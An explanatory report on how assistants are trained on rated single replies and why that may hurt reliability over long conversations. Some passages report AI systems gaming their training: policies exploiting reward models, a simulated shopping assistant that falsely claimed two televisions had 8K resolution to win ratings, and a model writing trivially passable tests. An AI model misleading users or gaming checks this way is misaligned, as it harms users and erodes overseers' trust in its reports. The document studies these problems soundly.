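# Training assistants on single replies and their reliability over long conversations

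## How assistants are trained on rated replies, and what reliability over a conversation means

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a language model, a program that predicts text, which a company has trained further to answer people rather than just continue their sentences. In much of this further training, the model writes a reply, a person or another program scores it, and the developers adjust the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually covers a single reply, but people use assistants in conversations, where the reply that looks best now may not be the one that gets the user to a good result ten messages later.

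It is hard to tell whether this mismatch does real harm, because an assistant's performance can drop in long conversations for other reasons too. For example, a long input may be harder to use than a short one.

### From predicting text to answering people

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text, mostly from the web. The resulting model has learned a great deal but is awkward to talk to. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" by continuing the pattern with another question, "What is the capital of Germany?"

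Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of this. The model goes on predicting text, but now the text consists of requests followed by good replies. The recipe that later assistants built on comes from OpenAI's InstructGPT, for which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 such prompts. Tülu 3, an open model that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million, mostly with replies from other language models. Developers can include conversations at this stage by cutting them up: a conversation of five turns becomes five training examples, each with one assistant reply to predict and everything before it as context. (A turn is one user message together with the assistant's reply to it. The history is everything in the conversation before the reply that the model is writing.)

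The next step is to collect human judgements. People often find it easier to pick the better of two replies than to write an excellent one. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues collected comparisons during live conversations (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). A crowdworker chatted with a model, chose between two possible replies at each of the model's turns, and continued the conversation from the chosen reply. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons.

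These judgements are noisy. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

### The reward model

A training run produces too many replies for people to rate them all. Bai and colleagues, for example, trained on roughly half a million prompts. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which reply people will prefer. It is usually a language model with a small addition at the end that turns its internal state into a single number.

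The standard way to connect these numbers to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model. Write x for the input, y⁺ for the reply that the rater chose, y⁻ for the one the rater rejected, and r(x, y) for the reward model's score. Then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Suppose one reply scores 2 and the other scores 1. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will choose the higher-scoring reply 73% of the time. With a difference of 3 the prediction rises to 95%, and with equal scores it is 50%. During training, the penalty for each comparison in the data is −log P, where P is the predicted probability of the rater's actual choice. For scores of 2 and 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose the higher-scoring reply and 1.31 if the rater chose the other one. Training shifts the scores to reduce the total penalty.

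Only differences between scores matter here. Adding 10 to both replies' scores changes nothing, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the same holds for any amount that depends only on x. In a conversation, the two replies being compared follow the same history, so the comparisons don't directly measure whether one history leaves the conversation in a better position than another. A reward model might learn some of this anyway, but its training doesn't require it.

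### Training the policy

The last step is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure carries the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. The policy receives an input and writes a reply, the reward model scores the reply, and an algorithm (PPO, in the original method) raises or lowers the probability of replies like it. The goal is to maximise

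E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

that is, the average score minus a penalty for distance from the starting point. Here π is the policy and π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average, over replies that the policy writes, of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x). If the policy has come to give some reply eight times the probability that the frozen copy gives it, the logarithm is about 2.1, and with β at 0.1 that reply costs about 0.2 points of reward.

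The penalty exists because the reward model was trained on a particular range of replies, and its scores are unreliable outside that range. A policy optimized far enough for the score tends to produce replies that the reward model overrates, a problem called reward hacking. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves some variety, so that the policy doesn't collapse onto one high-scoring answer. The penalty's strength varies a good deal in practice. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient to 0.001 and thought they might not have needed the penalty.

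The procedure succeeded in producing replies that raters preferred. OpenAI's labellers chose the largest InstructGPT model's replies over those of plain GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time, though the training also somewhat reduced performance on standard tests.

Two variants come up often. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), from Rafailov and colleagues, fits the policy directly to the preference pairs, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning, and uses β · log(π / π_ref) in place of the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several replies to the same input and compares each one's score with the group's average, instead of using PPO's extra network to estimate how well a reply should score.

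### What "single-turn" means

The literature calls most of this single-turn training, a slightly unfortunate name because it suggests short prompts, when the input x can be a whole conversation, as it often is in Bai and colleagues' data. More recently, in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a model for clinical counselling. The model receives a multi-turn conversation with a patient and writes the counsellor's next reply, and a reward model built on psychologists' preferences scores that reply. This is still single-turn training, however long the conversation, because only the next reply gets a score.

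The training is single-turn because each episode ends after the policy receives a prompt, writes one reply and gets a reward. Ouyang and colleagues call their set-up a "bandit environment". The next prompt comes from a dataset and, as Lambert puts it in comparing RLHF with ordinary reinforcement learning, the reply "does not define the next prompt". So if the policy writes a vague or presumptuous reply, it never has to continue the resulting conversation during training. It may get a somewhat lower score, and then it receives an unrelated prompt.

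The main limitation seems to be that raters, and the reward models that imitate them, judge a reply from the conversation so far, without access to what comes after it. Difficulty following a long conversation seems to be a smaller problem. Bai and colleagues checked something close to this and found that their reward models predicted human choices slightly better on the first turn than on later turns, where accuracy stayed nearly flat. This is limited evidence, because the conversations were fairly short and the models date from 2022.

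A per-response reward is a score for a single reply, given without seeing how the conversation continues. A conversation-level reward scores the whole conversation, for example on whether it solved the user's problem. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) collects many methods that use conversation-level rewards. The easy way to apply RLHF to conversations, though, is to treat each turn as a separate single-turn problem, which *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) calls naive.

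Much of the appeal of training on single replies is convenience. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) observe in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that most widely used RLHF software targets single-turn objectives. They also explain why extending it to conversations is awkward. A policy needs someone to answer it to produce a conversation, but real users are generally not available during training, and it is hard to make a user simulator (a language model that plays the user) behave like a real user.

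### How practice has changed

The pipeline above dates from 2022, and by 2026 developers rely less on preference scores. For mathematics and code, they now largely use verifiable rewards, which are scores from an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches or the code passes a software test. Lambert, who worked on Tülu 3, traces the method's name to that project, which used it for a small final stage of about 10,000 prompts. DeepSeek's R1 model made it the central stage of training in January 2025. Baldo and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as now standard, mainly because a policy can train against them for much longer before the score stops reflecting the quality of the replies. Because the score is more trustworthy, many developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty.

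Many requests to assistants have no correct answer to check a reply against. One way to rate these replies is with a rubric, a written list of criteria. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a method in which a language model judges a reply on each criterion and the results are combined into one number. Baldo and colleagues object that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include, and argue that preference models remain valuable for open-ended work because they can capture qualities that are hard to list. Some developers use both. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an audio model for dialogue with preference comparisons as the main reward, plus rubric scores for aspects such as staying faithful to what the user said earlier.

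An experiment by Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, gives some idea of why preference models have survived. They trained copies of the same small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each and varied the prompts and the reward. The two runs that differ most compare like this:

| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended requests) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.6 | 4.3 |
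| Mathematics prompts, answer checker | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat prompts, preference reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Whether training used a preference model or an answer checker made little difference on mathematics. On open-ended requests, runs with the preference model did about twice as well, and runs with an answer checker scored low even when the questions came from many subjects. This is good evidence that training with a preference model teaches something that training with an answer checker doesn't, but AlpacaEval scores one reply to one request, so the result isn't evidence about conversations.

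Training with verifiable rewards is still single-turn in the sense that matters here, because a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem also rewards a single response. Coding agents are a partial exception. They act many times in a row and real software responds to each action, so their training can include the consequences of earlier steps. But a person with a half-formed request is harder to include in a training loop than software is.

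### Consistency, coherence and error recovery

Multi-turn reliability is how dependably an assistant reaches a good result over several turns. Three parts of it need defining, and one invented conversation can illustrate a failure in each.

Suppose a user tells an assistant they are planning a dinner for eight, then asks for a shopping list and gets one for six. When the user points this out, the assistant apologises and sends a new list with "for eight" at the top but the same quantities. This is a failure of *error recovery*, the ability to get a conversation back on course after a mistake, whether the assistant or the user made it. The assistant has to admit the mistake and also correct whatever depended on it, which here means the quantities.

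The user then asks for a starter, and the assistant proposes a salad with walnuts. The salad may be good in itself, but the suggestion ignores the first message, so it fails on *coherence*, which is the fit between a reply and everything relevant in the conversation so far. When the user asks again when to make the tart, the assistant says to make it on the morning of the dinner, since it's best fresh. This differs from its answer in the first turn, and nothing has happened since to justify the change. The reply therefore fails on *consistency*, which means not contradicting earlier statements or changing behaviour without a good reason. A new fact or a sound argument from the user would be a good reason, so never changing its mind doesn't make an assistant consistent in the useful sense.

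The boundaries are not sharp. The *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report*, for example, treats coherence across turns as part of consistency. The distinction is still useful because self-contradiction and forgetting what the user said can have different causes.

The dinner conversation is also only one run. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same user making the same requests might get flawless help on the next attempt. An assistant that handles the dinner well nine times in ten is more reliable than one that does so five times in ten, even if their best conversations are equally good.

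## Why the best-rated reply at each turn may not make the best conversation

A series of highly rated replies can add up to a poor conversation. *COLLABLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants help writing an engaging article. The assistant drafts an introduction, and later a conclusion. Each is helpful on its own, but the two may not fit together. The assistant might have done better to ask whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone before writing it, but a rater could easily prefer a finished paragraph to that question.

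### Two ways to score a conversation

To state this problem, researchers usually model a conversation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of a series of choices in which each choice changes the situation for the next. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) defines the state at turn h as the history s_h, which includes the user's latest message, and the action as the assistant's reply y_h. The user then writes another message, and the probability of each possible message depends on both s_h and y_h. The reply and the new message join the history, and the process repeats until the last turn, H.

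There are two natural things to maximise. One is the sum of the per-response rewards,

E[r(s₁, y₁) + r(s₂, y₂) + … + r(s_H, y_H)],

and the other is a reward for the conversation as a whole,

E[R(s_H, y_H)],

where s_H and y_H together contain everything that either side wrote. E stands for the average over the replies that the policy might write and the messages that the user might send back. The two objectives can disagree because R may depend on something that no single r measures, such as whether the article hangs together.

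Single-turn training counts only the reward for the current reply, not the sum over the conversation, because each episode ends after one reply. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that this amounts to setting the discount factor, the weight on future rewards, to zero. They call this an "unexplained decision" for models that people use in dialogue.

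We can compare replies by Q(s, y), the expected conversation-level reward if the assistant writes y after the history s and then continues as it normally would. The best reply for the conversation is the one with the highest Q. Training on r, which is highest for the reply raters like best, does harm when r and Q rank the replies differently.

### An example: asking or answering

Suppose a user pastes in a recipe and writes "Can you convert this for me?" They want metric units with probability 0.6 and quantities for a different number of people with probability 0.4. The assistant can convert the units straight away or ask which they mean. Raters score the immediate answer 0.7 and the clarifying question 0.4, so training on single replies favours answering.

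Now score the whole conversation. Let it be worth 1 if the user ends up with the right recipe and 0 if not, minus 0.05 for an extra turn. An immediate answer is right 60% of the time. Otherwise the user corrects the assistant, which takes another turn, and the assistant then gets it right with probability r (a plain number here, unlike the reward function r(s, y)). The value of answering is

0.6 + 0.4 × (r − 0.05) = 0.6 + 0.4r − 0.02.

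If the assistant recovers from a wrong guess half the time (r = 0.5), guessing is worth 0.78. Asking succeeds with probability 0.95 but always takes an extra turn, which lowers its value to 0.90. Guessing is better only when r is above 0.8.

With r still at 0.5, answering would be better than asking if the metric reading had a probability above about 0.82, or if the question drove away more than about 13% of users (counting those conversations as worth nothing). So a conversation-level reward favours clarifying questions only in some cases. The choice depends on how ambiguous the request is, how well the assistant recovers and how patient the user is, whereas the ratings of 0.7 and 0.4 stay the same whatever r is.

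Adding up the ratings wouldn't solve this. Suppose raters give every answer 0.7. Asking first then totals 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 over the conversation, and answering at once totals 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.98 on average. Asking scores higher only because it produces more replies to rate, and it would score higher even if the request had just one possible reading. Averaging the ratings reverses the result, with 0.55 for asking and 0.70 for answering. Baldo and colleagues trained a policy on an average of this kind over simulated conversations, and the policy still learned to exploit the reward model.

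Real training departs from the conversation-level objective in three ways: raters don't see what a reply leads to, the policy is trained on conversation histories it didn't produce, and the raters are not the people who made the requests. These differ in their remedies and in the evidence for them.

### Raters do not see what a reply leads to

A rater choosing between the metric recipe and the question would need to know how the user would answer the question and how the assistant would use the answer. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* makes this argument for comparing whole conversations instead of single replies. It also gives the example of a seller whose very high opening price looks like a mistake at that turn but can be part of a sound strategy.

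Preference datasets seldom show how a reply affects the rest of the conversation. According to *MUSIC* (2025), the widely used ones contain mostly single-turn pairs, or longer conversations that differ only in the final turn. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this biases raters towards "complete but presumptuous answers", because a clarifying question alone doesn't give the user what they asked for.

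Raters can try to think ahead, but the reply itself may influence their forecast. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *RLHS* with a simulated shopping assistant. Only the assistant could see the features of the three products, so the customer had to rely on its advice. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played both the customer and the rater. The true utility of a conversation was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product that failed their requirement, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid.

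When training used ratings given before customers found out what they had bought, satisfaction rose steadily while true utility fell below zero, meaning customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one case the assistant claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. When Liang and colleagues instead simulated the purchase and showed the rater its outcome before asking for a rating, utility rose during training and became positive.

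They traced this effect to a training step, although in an artificial setting that gave the assistant an unusually good opportunity to mislead. The misleading ratings came at the end of the interaction, so scoring the whole conversation wouldn't have been enough. The rater also needed to know what happened afterwards.

### The policy practises on histories it did not produce

When a model is trained on single replies, the conversation history usually comes from a dataset, in which another model or an older version of the same one wrote the assistant's earlier replies. In use, the model continues from its own replies. Statisticians call this difference between training inputs and later inputs covariate shift. It can get worse as a conversation proceeds, because one unusual reply creates a history unlike those in the dataset, and the model may then write an even stranger one.

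The way developers collect comparisons may add to the problem. When Bai and colleagues collected conversations to train helpfulness, for example, crowdworkers continued from the reply they found more helpful. Those histories therefore contain the better of two replies at every turn, whereas a deployed assistant's worse replies stay in the conversation.

In a fairly clean test, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B with three preference-optimisation algorithms, DPO, RLOO and REBEL. The model learned only from its last reply in each conversation. In one condition the earlier turns came from a dataset, and in the other the model had produced them by talking to a user simulator. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model to the original, over five-turn conversations from 500 test prompts.

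| Algorithm | Training histories | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average, turns 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Dataset | 48.4 | 42.6 | 44.3 |
| RLOO | Policy's own | 46.2 | 46.2 | 48.0 |
| DPO | Dataset | 56.2 | 48.8 | 51.6 |
| DPO | Policy's own | 56.8 | 52.4 | 53.7 |
| REBEL | Dataset | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| REBEL | Policy's own | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |

At turn 1, training on the policy's own histories gave no consistent advantage, which is expected because there are no earlier replies to continue from. By turn 5, it improved win rates by 3.6 to 9.4 points across all three algorithms. Sampling error on a single win rate is about two points, so the smaller differences would be weak evidence on their own, but all the differences are in the same direction.

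However, training and testing used the same user simulator, so the policy may partly have learned to deal with that simulator. In another experiment, Gao and colleagues removed this explanation by taking the user's messages from existing datasets. Training on the policy's own replies still helped, by 3 points on the dataset from the main experiment and by only about half a point on Anthropic's dialogues. The mismatch of histories therefore seems to cause a real loss, though it can be quite small.

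The mismatch may matter more for recovery than these averages suggest. A model that never continues from its own mistakes during training gets no direct practice at correcting them, which would tend to keep r low in the recipe example. Gao and colleagues suggest that the mismatch also explains why models fail to ask questions or correct themselves, but they measured win rates, which don't isolate either behaviour.

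### Raters are not the users who asked

The user with the recipe knows what they meant by "convert", but a rater has to guess. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) includes this difference in its statement of the problem. A good assistant would maximise the expected usefulness of the whole conversation across real users and their goals, whereas RLHF maximises the expected usefulness of one reply across the requests and goals found among paid annotators.

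This difference would remain even if raters reasoned perfectly about the rest of the conversation. Suppose they think the metric reading has a probability of 0.9, but among actual users it is 0.6. With r at 0.5, a rater would value answering at 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.945 and asking at 0.90, and would choose to answer. For the actual users, answering is worth only 0.78. Taking a majority vote among raters can make this worse by removing the less common reading from the data. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by keeping each person's judgement and choosing the reply that works for the most people.

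Herlihy and colleagues mention other ways annotators may differ from users. Annotators tend to like longer replies than users do, perhaps because a long reply covers more possibilities and the annotator doesn't have to use it. Annotators may also give the judgement they think the developers expect.

How much this matters depends on how often users leave out something important. Herlihy and colleagues had GPT-4 classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, and it labelled more than 23% as severely under-specified, meaning that a good answer would be difficult without more information. The true share could be well above or below 23%, because the classifier made many errors. On synthetic requests with known labels, it was right 62% of the time. It caught only 14% of the severely under-specified requests, and 42% of the requests it flagged as severely under-specified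 were not.

They also found that GPT-4 usually answered directly, however much the user had left out. To test whether asking questions would work better, they set up a film recommendation task in which the user had up to four requirements and mentioned only some. A simulated user supplied any missing requirements the assistant asked about. The score was the fraction of requirements that the recommended films met. An assistant that asked up to three questions scored zero at the first step, since it had recommended nothing, but by the second step it scored higher than one that answered directly, especially when the user had left out a lot. Its first replies were also the shortest, which matters because users also spend time reading long answers to the wrong question.

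The design of this experiment rather favors asking questions. The conversation ended as soon as the assistant recommended something, so the user could never correct a poor recommendation (r was zero, in terms of the recipe example). The simulated user also answered every question truthfully and never gave up, and Herlihy and colleagues acknowledge that real users will vary. Earlier studies found that people do engage with clarifying questions from search engines. That is encouraging, though the situation is not quite the same.

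The experiment also does not show that GPT-4's habits come from its training. Herlihy and colleagues conjecture that they do, but did not compare checkpoints from before and after RLHF. *ICPO* (2026), however, states outright that reinforcement learning makes models less inclined to ask clarifying questions. The experiment does support the claim that answering immediately can be a poor policy when users leave things out.

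### When scoring single replies would be enough

Training can still score one reply at a time, because the fault was in what the scores measured. In the recipe example, suppose raters scored each reply by its expected value for the whole conversation, giving 0.78 to answering and 0.90 to asking. Ordinary per-response training would then teach the policy to ask.

Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let π be the current policy and Qᵖ(s, y) the expected result of writing y after history s and then continuing with π. If single-turn training produces a new policy whose replies, at every history, have an average Qᵖ at least as high as those of π, then the new policy's conversations are at least as good on average as π's, from any starting point. By assumption, using the new policy for the first reply and π from then on does not lower the expected result. Using the new policy for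 the second reply as well does not lower it either, by the same reasoning applied to the history reached by then, and so on to the end of the conversation.

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on six negotiation tasks with a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Two of their methods used GRPO on one reply at a time. The first treated each turn as an independent problem, and the second scored replies with a model fitted to logs of complete negotiations to predict the final result. On held-out negotiations, the second method did better in five of the six tasks. The gain was substantial in some (0.70 against 0.58 in dividing a set of objects, and 0.35 against 0.28 in negotiating a job offer) and negligible in haggling over a price (0.55 against 0.54). In the remaining task, the first method was very slightly ahead. The measure rewards finishing quickly, but the deals themselves were also better than the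 starting model's in all six tasks.

Raters may already do something like this. Knox and colleagues suggest that when people compare two actions, they judge how far each falls short of the best available one, a shortfall called regret. In the example, asking has a regret of zero and answering has a regret of 0.90 − 0.78 = 0.12. If human preferences reflect regret, then what developers call a reward model has learned the negative of regret, and choosing the highest-scoring reply at each turn is correct. Setting the discount factor to zero would do no harm, because the scores would already account for later turns.

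This would help explain why single-turn RLHF has worked as well as it has. Knox and colleagues cite their own earlier finding that regret predicts people's choices better than immediate reward does, and *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise argues that raters compare replies with alternatives they imagine. But the experiments in Knox and colleagues' paper used small grid worlds and computer-generated preferences. For language models, the regret account is a possible interpretation of the ratings, and whether it is correct depends on how well raters can foresee a conversation.

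Zhang and colleagues' experiment bears on this more directly. They took models that always asked a clarifying question before answering a factual query, and used DPO to train two copies of each to prefer some questions over others. For one copy, an existing reward model trained on 3.8 million single-turn comparisons ranked the questions. For the other, the ranking depended on whether the model gave the right answer after a simulated user replied. Both copies learned from pairs of single replies, and only the labels differed. The score below, out of 100, measures how well the final answers matched the ones users wanted.

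| Starting model | Before DPO | Single-turn reward model | Labels from the next turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 25.9 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 | 31.5 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma | 28.8 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

Looking one turn ahead was better by four to six points in each case. Some of this advantage may come from the next-turn labels, which relied on known correct answers that the reward model didn't have. Because all these models always asked a question, the experiment tests how well they chose a useful one and leaves open whether raters undervalue asking. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary preference scores already contain a good forecast.

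Developers can also include forecasts in the score deliberately. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose training an AI system one step at a time, with a reward that includes an overseer's estimate of how useful each step will be later. They leave actual outcomes out of the reward because a system that learns from them can discover multi-step plans that earn a high reward in ways the overseer doesn't understand. In one of their experiments, a model wrote software tests and then the code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass, but their method did not.

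The method keeps the system from learning good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise, and its developers don't recommend it for current models. The system would also still have an incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step, so the method wouldn't prevent sycophancy. Liang and colleagues found a similar problem with their shopping assistant, where showing the rater an outcome helped. A developer who wants the score to account for a reply's later effects has to choose between forecasts, which a persuasive reply can distort, and outcomes, which a system may learn to bring about by undesirable means.

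Even a good forecast of a reply's effect on the conversation goes out of date. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* includes an experiment with a model teacher and a model student. One version of single-turn training continued the lesson from each of two candidate replies and compared the completed lessons, which is close to the ideal score. A judge model still preferred the lessons produced by training on whole conversations 59% to 63% of the time, depending on the algorithm. Labels from the completed lessons worked no better than labels from a judge model that estimated each reply's effect.

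One explanation the paper offers is that the estimates described the policy before training, and training then changed the policy. The recipe example has the same weakness. The right choice there depends on r, a property of the assistant that a rater can't determine from the conversation. If training raised r from 0.5 to 0.9, answering at once would be worth 0.94, and a label that had correctly favoured asking would be wrong. Jiang and colleagues deal with this by collecting new conversations and refitting the predictive score after each round of training.

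## Guessing what the user means instead of asking

If training undervalues clarifying questions, the effect should be visible in how assistants talk. Researchers look for it by studying grounding acts, a term from research on human conversation for things a speaker says to establish shared understanding. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) measured three kinds of grounding act in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*.

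A clarification request checks what the other person meant, as in "Do you mean this Friday?" An acknowledgement, such as "I see", signals understanding, and the study counted a message as one only if it did nothing else. A follow-up question asks for more about something the speaker has already understood, as in "How did your sister react?" Putting "OK" in front helps tell the two kinds of question apart. "OK, how did your sister react?" sounds natural, but "OK, do you mean this Friday?" sounds slightly odd, because "OK" signals understanding and the speaker hasn't understood yet.

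### How often models check their understanding

Shaikh and colleagues took 100 dialogues between people from each of three collections: emotional support chats, English lessons, and attempts to persuade someone to give to charity. For every message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they gave a language model the original conversation up to that point and had it write its own version. GPT-4 then labelled the grounding acts in both the human and model messages.

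On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. In the emotional support chats, people asked follow-up questions in 27.9% of their messages, and the model did so in 10.8% of its messages. People asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages, and the model never did.

Frequency isn't everything, since an assistant could ask plenty of questions at the wrong moments. The study therefore also used Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

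κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of messages on which the model and the human made the same choice, and p_e is the share on which they would match by chance. Given how often each asked follow-up questions in the support chats, they would match by chance on 67% of messages. The model's κ of 0.12 corresponds to a match on about 71%, barely more than chance.

We shouldn't expect a κ of 1, because there is often more than one good reply. When two counsellors independently continued the same 50 support conversations, their κ ranged from 0.29 for acknowledgements to 0.48 for clarification requests, though the 0.48 is based on only four cases. So the models were worse than people at choosing when to use each kind of reply, but agreement between people was also limited.

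### Following the habit through training

To find out where the habit comes from, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, and repeated the support chat test on ten checkpoints (saved copies) from each of two training stages. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, made no clear difference to agreement with humans. The second stage was DPO on UltraFeedback, a set of reply comparisons rated by a language model. Agreement fell during this stage, with correlations between training steps and κ of −0.70 for follow-up questions, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarification requests.

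Those correlations describe how steadily agreement fell and leave out how far. The figures for the model before and after DPO are less dramatic:

| Act | Rate, humans | Rate before DPO | Rate after DPO | κ before | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Acknowledgement | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Clarification request | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.12 | 0.10 |

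According to the paper's abstract, preference training reduces grounding acts, but in this experiment only follow-up questions became rarer. Acknowledgements and clarification requests became more common, while agreement (κ) on when to use them fell. After DPO, the model wrote "I understand" more often than the human supporters did, and more often in the wrong places. The changes in κ are all within the margin of error. The two rates for clarification requests correspond to about five and ten messages out of eleven hundred, so the difference between them is weak evidence.

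DPO also began from the fine-tuning checkpoint with the highest measured agreement. The measurements were noisy, so that score was probably partly luck, and some decline afterwards would be likely even if DPO had no effect. Luck alone wouldn't explain a steady decline, however.

A second test strengthens the result. The researchers ran the same measurements on Llama 7B models that another group had trained on human preferences, including the Anthropic comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected. With both DPO and PPO, κ fell for all three acts. For clarification requests, it fell from 0.14 to 0.05 with DPO and to 0.07 with PPO. The raw rates fell in five of the six comparisons. Together, the two tests are reasonable evidence that preference training makes models worse at judging when to check their understanding, and weaker evidence that it makes them check less often.

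The preference data is a likely reason models guess instead of asking. In UltraFeedback, 13.8% of the preferred replies contain a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. The count includes every question, including closing offers such as "Would you like more detail?", and replies with questions might have been rejected for other reasons. Still, training on these pairs mildly discourages a model from asking. Questions were already rare in the fine-tuning examples, appearing in about 12% of conversations.

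### The same habit without raters

A similar shift occurs when nobody rates the replies, so human or simulated raters can't be the whole explanation. *ICPO* trained Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In its test conversations, the user opens with a problem that lacks some of its conditions and supplies the missing ones over later turns. After training, the models tried to answer these incomplete problems more often and asked questions or expressed doubt less often.

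It is unsurprising that the models guess, since a guess is sometimes right and a clarifying question always scores 0 because the episode ends before anyone can answer it. The training problems also included all the information needed, so the models never practised on a case where they should have asked. Only the first cause comes from ending the episode after one reply, and the experiment doesn't separate the two.

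As a remedy, *ICPO* trains the model on complete problems, with the usual reward, and on versions of them from which another language model has removed one or two conditions. For incomplete problems, a judge model scores a reply 1 if it asks, discusses, hedges or declines to answer, and 0 if it attempts a solution. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on six single-turn mathematics tests and at the end of the multi-turn conversations.

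| Model | Training | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | None beyond the released model | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| | Verifiable reward | 22.9 | 26.1 |
| | *ICPO* | 23.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None beyond the released model | 27.7 | 35.4 |
| | Verifiable reward | 37.8 | 47.2 |
| | *ICPO* | 38.2 | 55.4 |

Training with the ordinary verifiable reward improved multi-turn accuracy a good deal, presumably because the models became better at mathematics. Answering too early seems to have limited that improvement. *ICPO* raised multi-turn accuracy further without lowering single-turn results. The paper describes the improvement as 75% over ordinary training, but that number matches the gain over the released models. The gain over ordinary training is 26% for the smaller model and 17% for the larger one.

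Not all of the improvement comes from recognising ambiguity. Several general methods for keeping a model's replies varied during training also helped, and the best one brought the larger model to 51.6. The simulated user also keeps supplying conditions, so a model can do well in this test just by waiting. *ICPO* rewards a refusal as much as a well-chosen question, so it mainly teaches a model to hold back from answering.

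### Whether more recent assistants ask

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examines real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in 2% of their turns. They "overresponded" in 45%, giving more than the user had reasonably asked for, which is another way of dealing with an unclear request.

In a comparison dataset where a person played the assistant, that person also asked for clarification in 2% of turns, so the 2% figure for AI assistants is weaker evidence of a problem than it seems. But users corrected the human assistants in only 3% of their own turns, and the AI assistants in 18%. The comparison is loose because the tasks were different (the human assistants mostly handled things like hotel bookings), but it suggests that counting questions is a poor way to judge an assistant, and that counting the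 misunderstandings users have to fix would be better.

Models may fail to ask for clarification even when they can recognise that a question is ambiguous. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) tested ten models on 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films. Asked directly whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When they simply had to respond, even the models that asked for clarification most did so for only about 5% of ambiguous questions, and giving them relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

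"Knowing" slightly overstates what the models can do, since many of them also labelled clear questions ambiguous. Su and Cardie attribute the guessing to reward signals that favour answers, but they didn't compare checkpoints to test that explanation. The models they tested were also old by 2026 standards, with GPT-4.1 among the newest.

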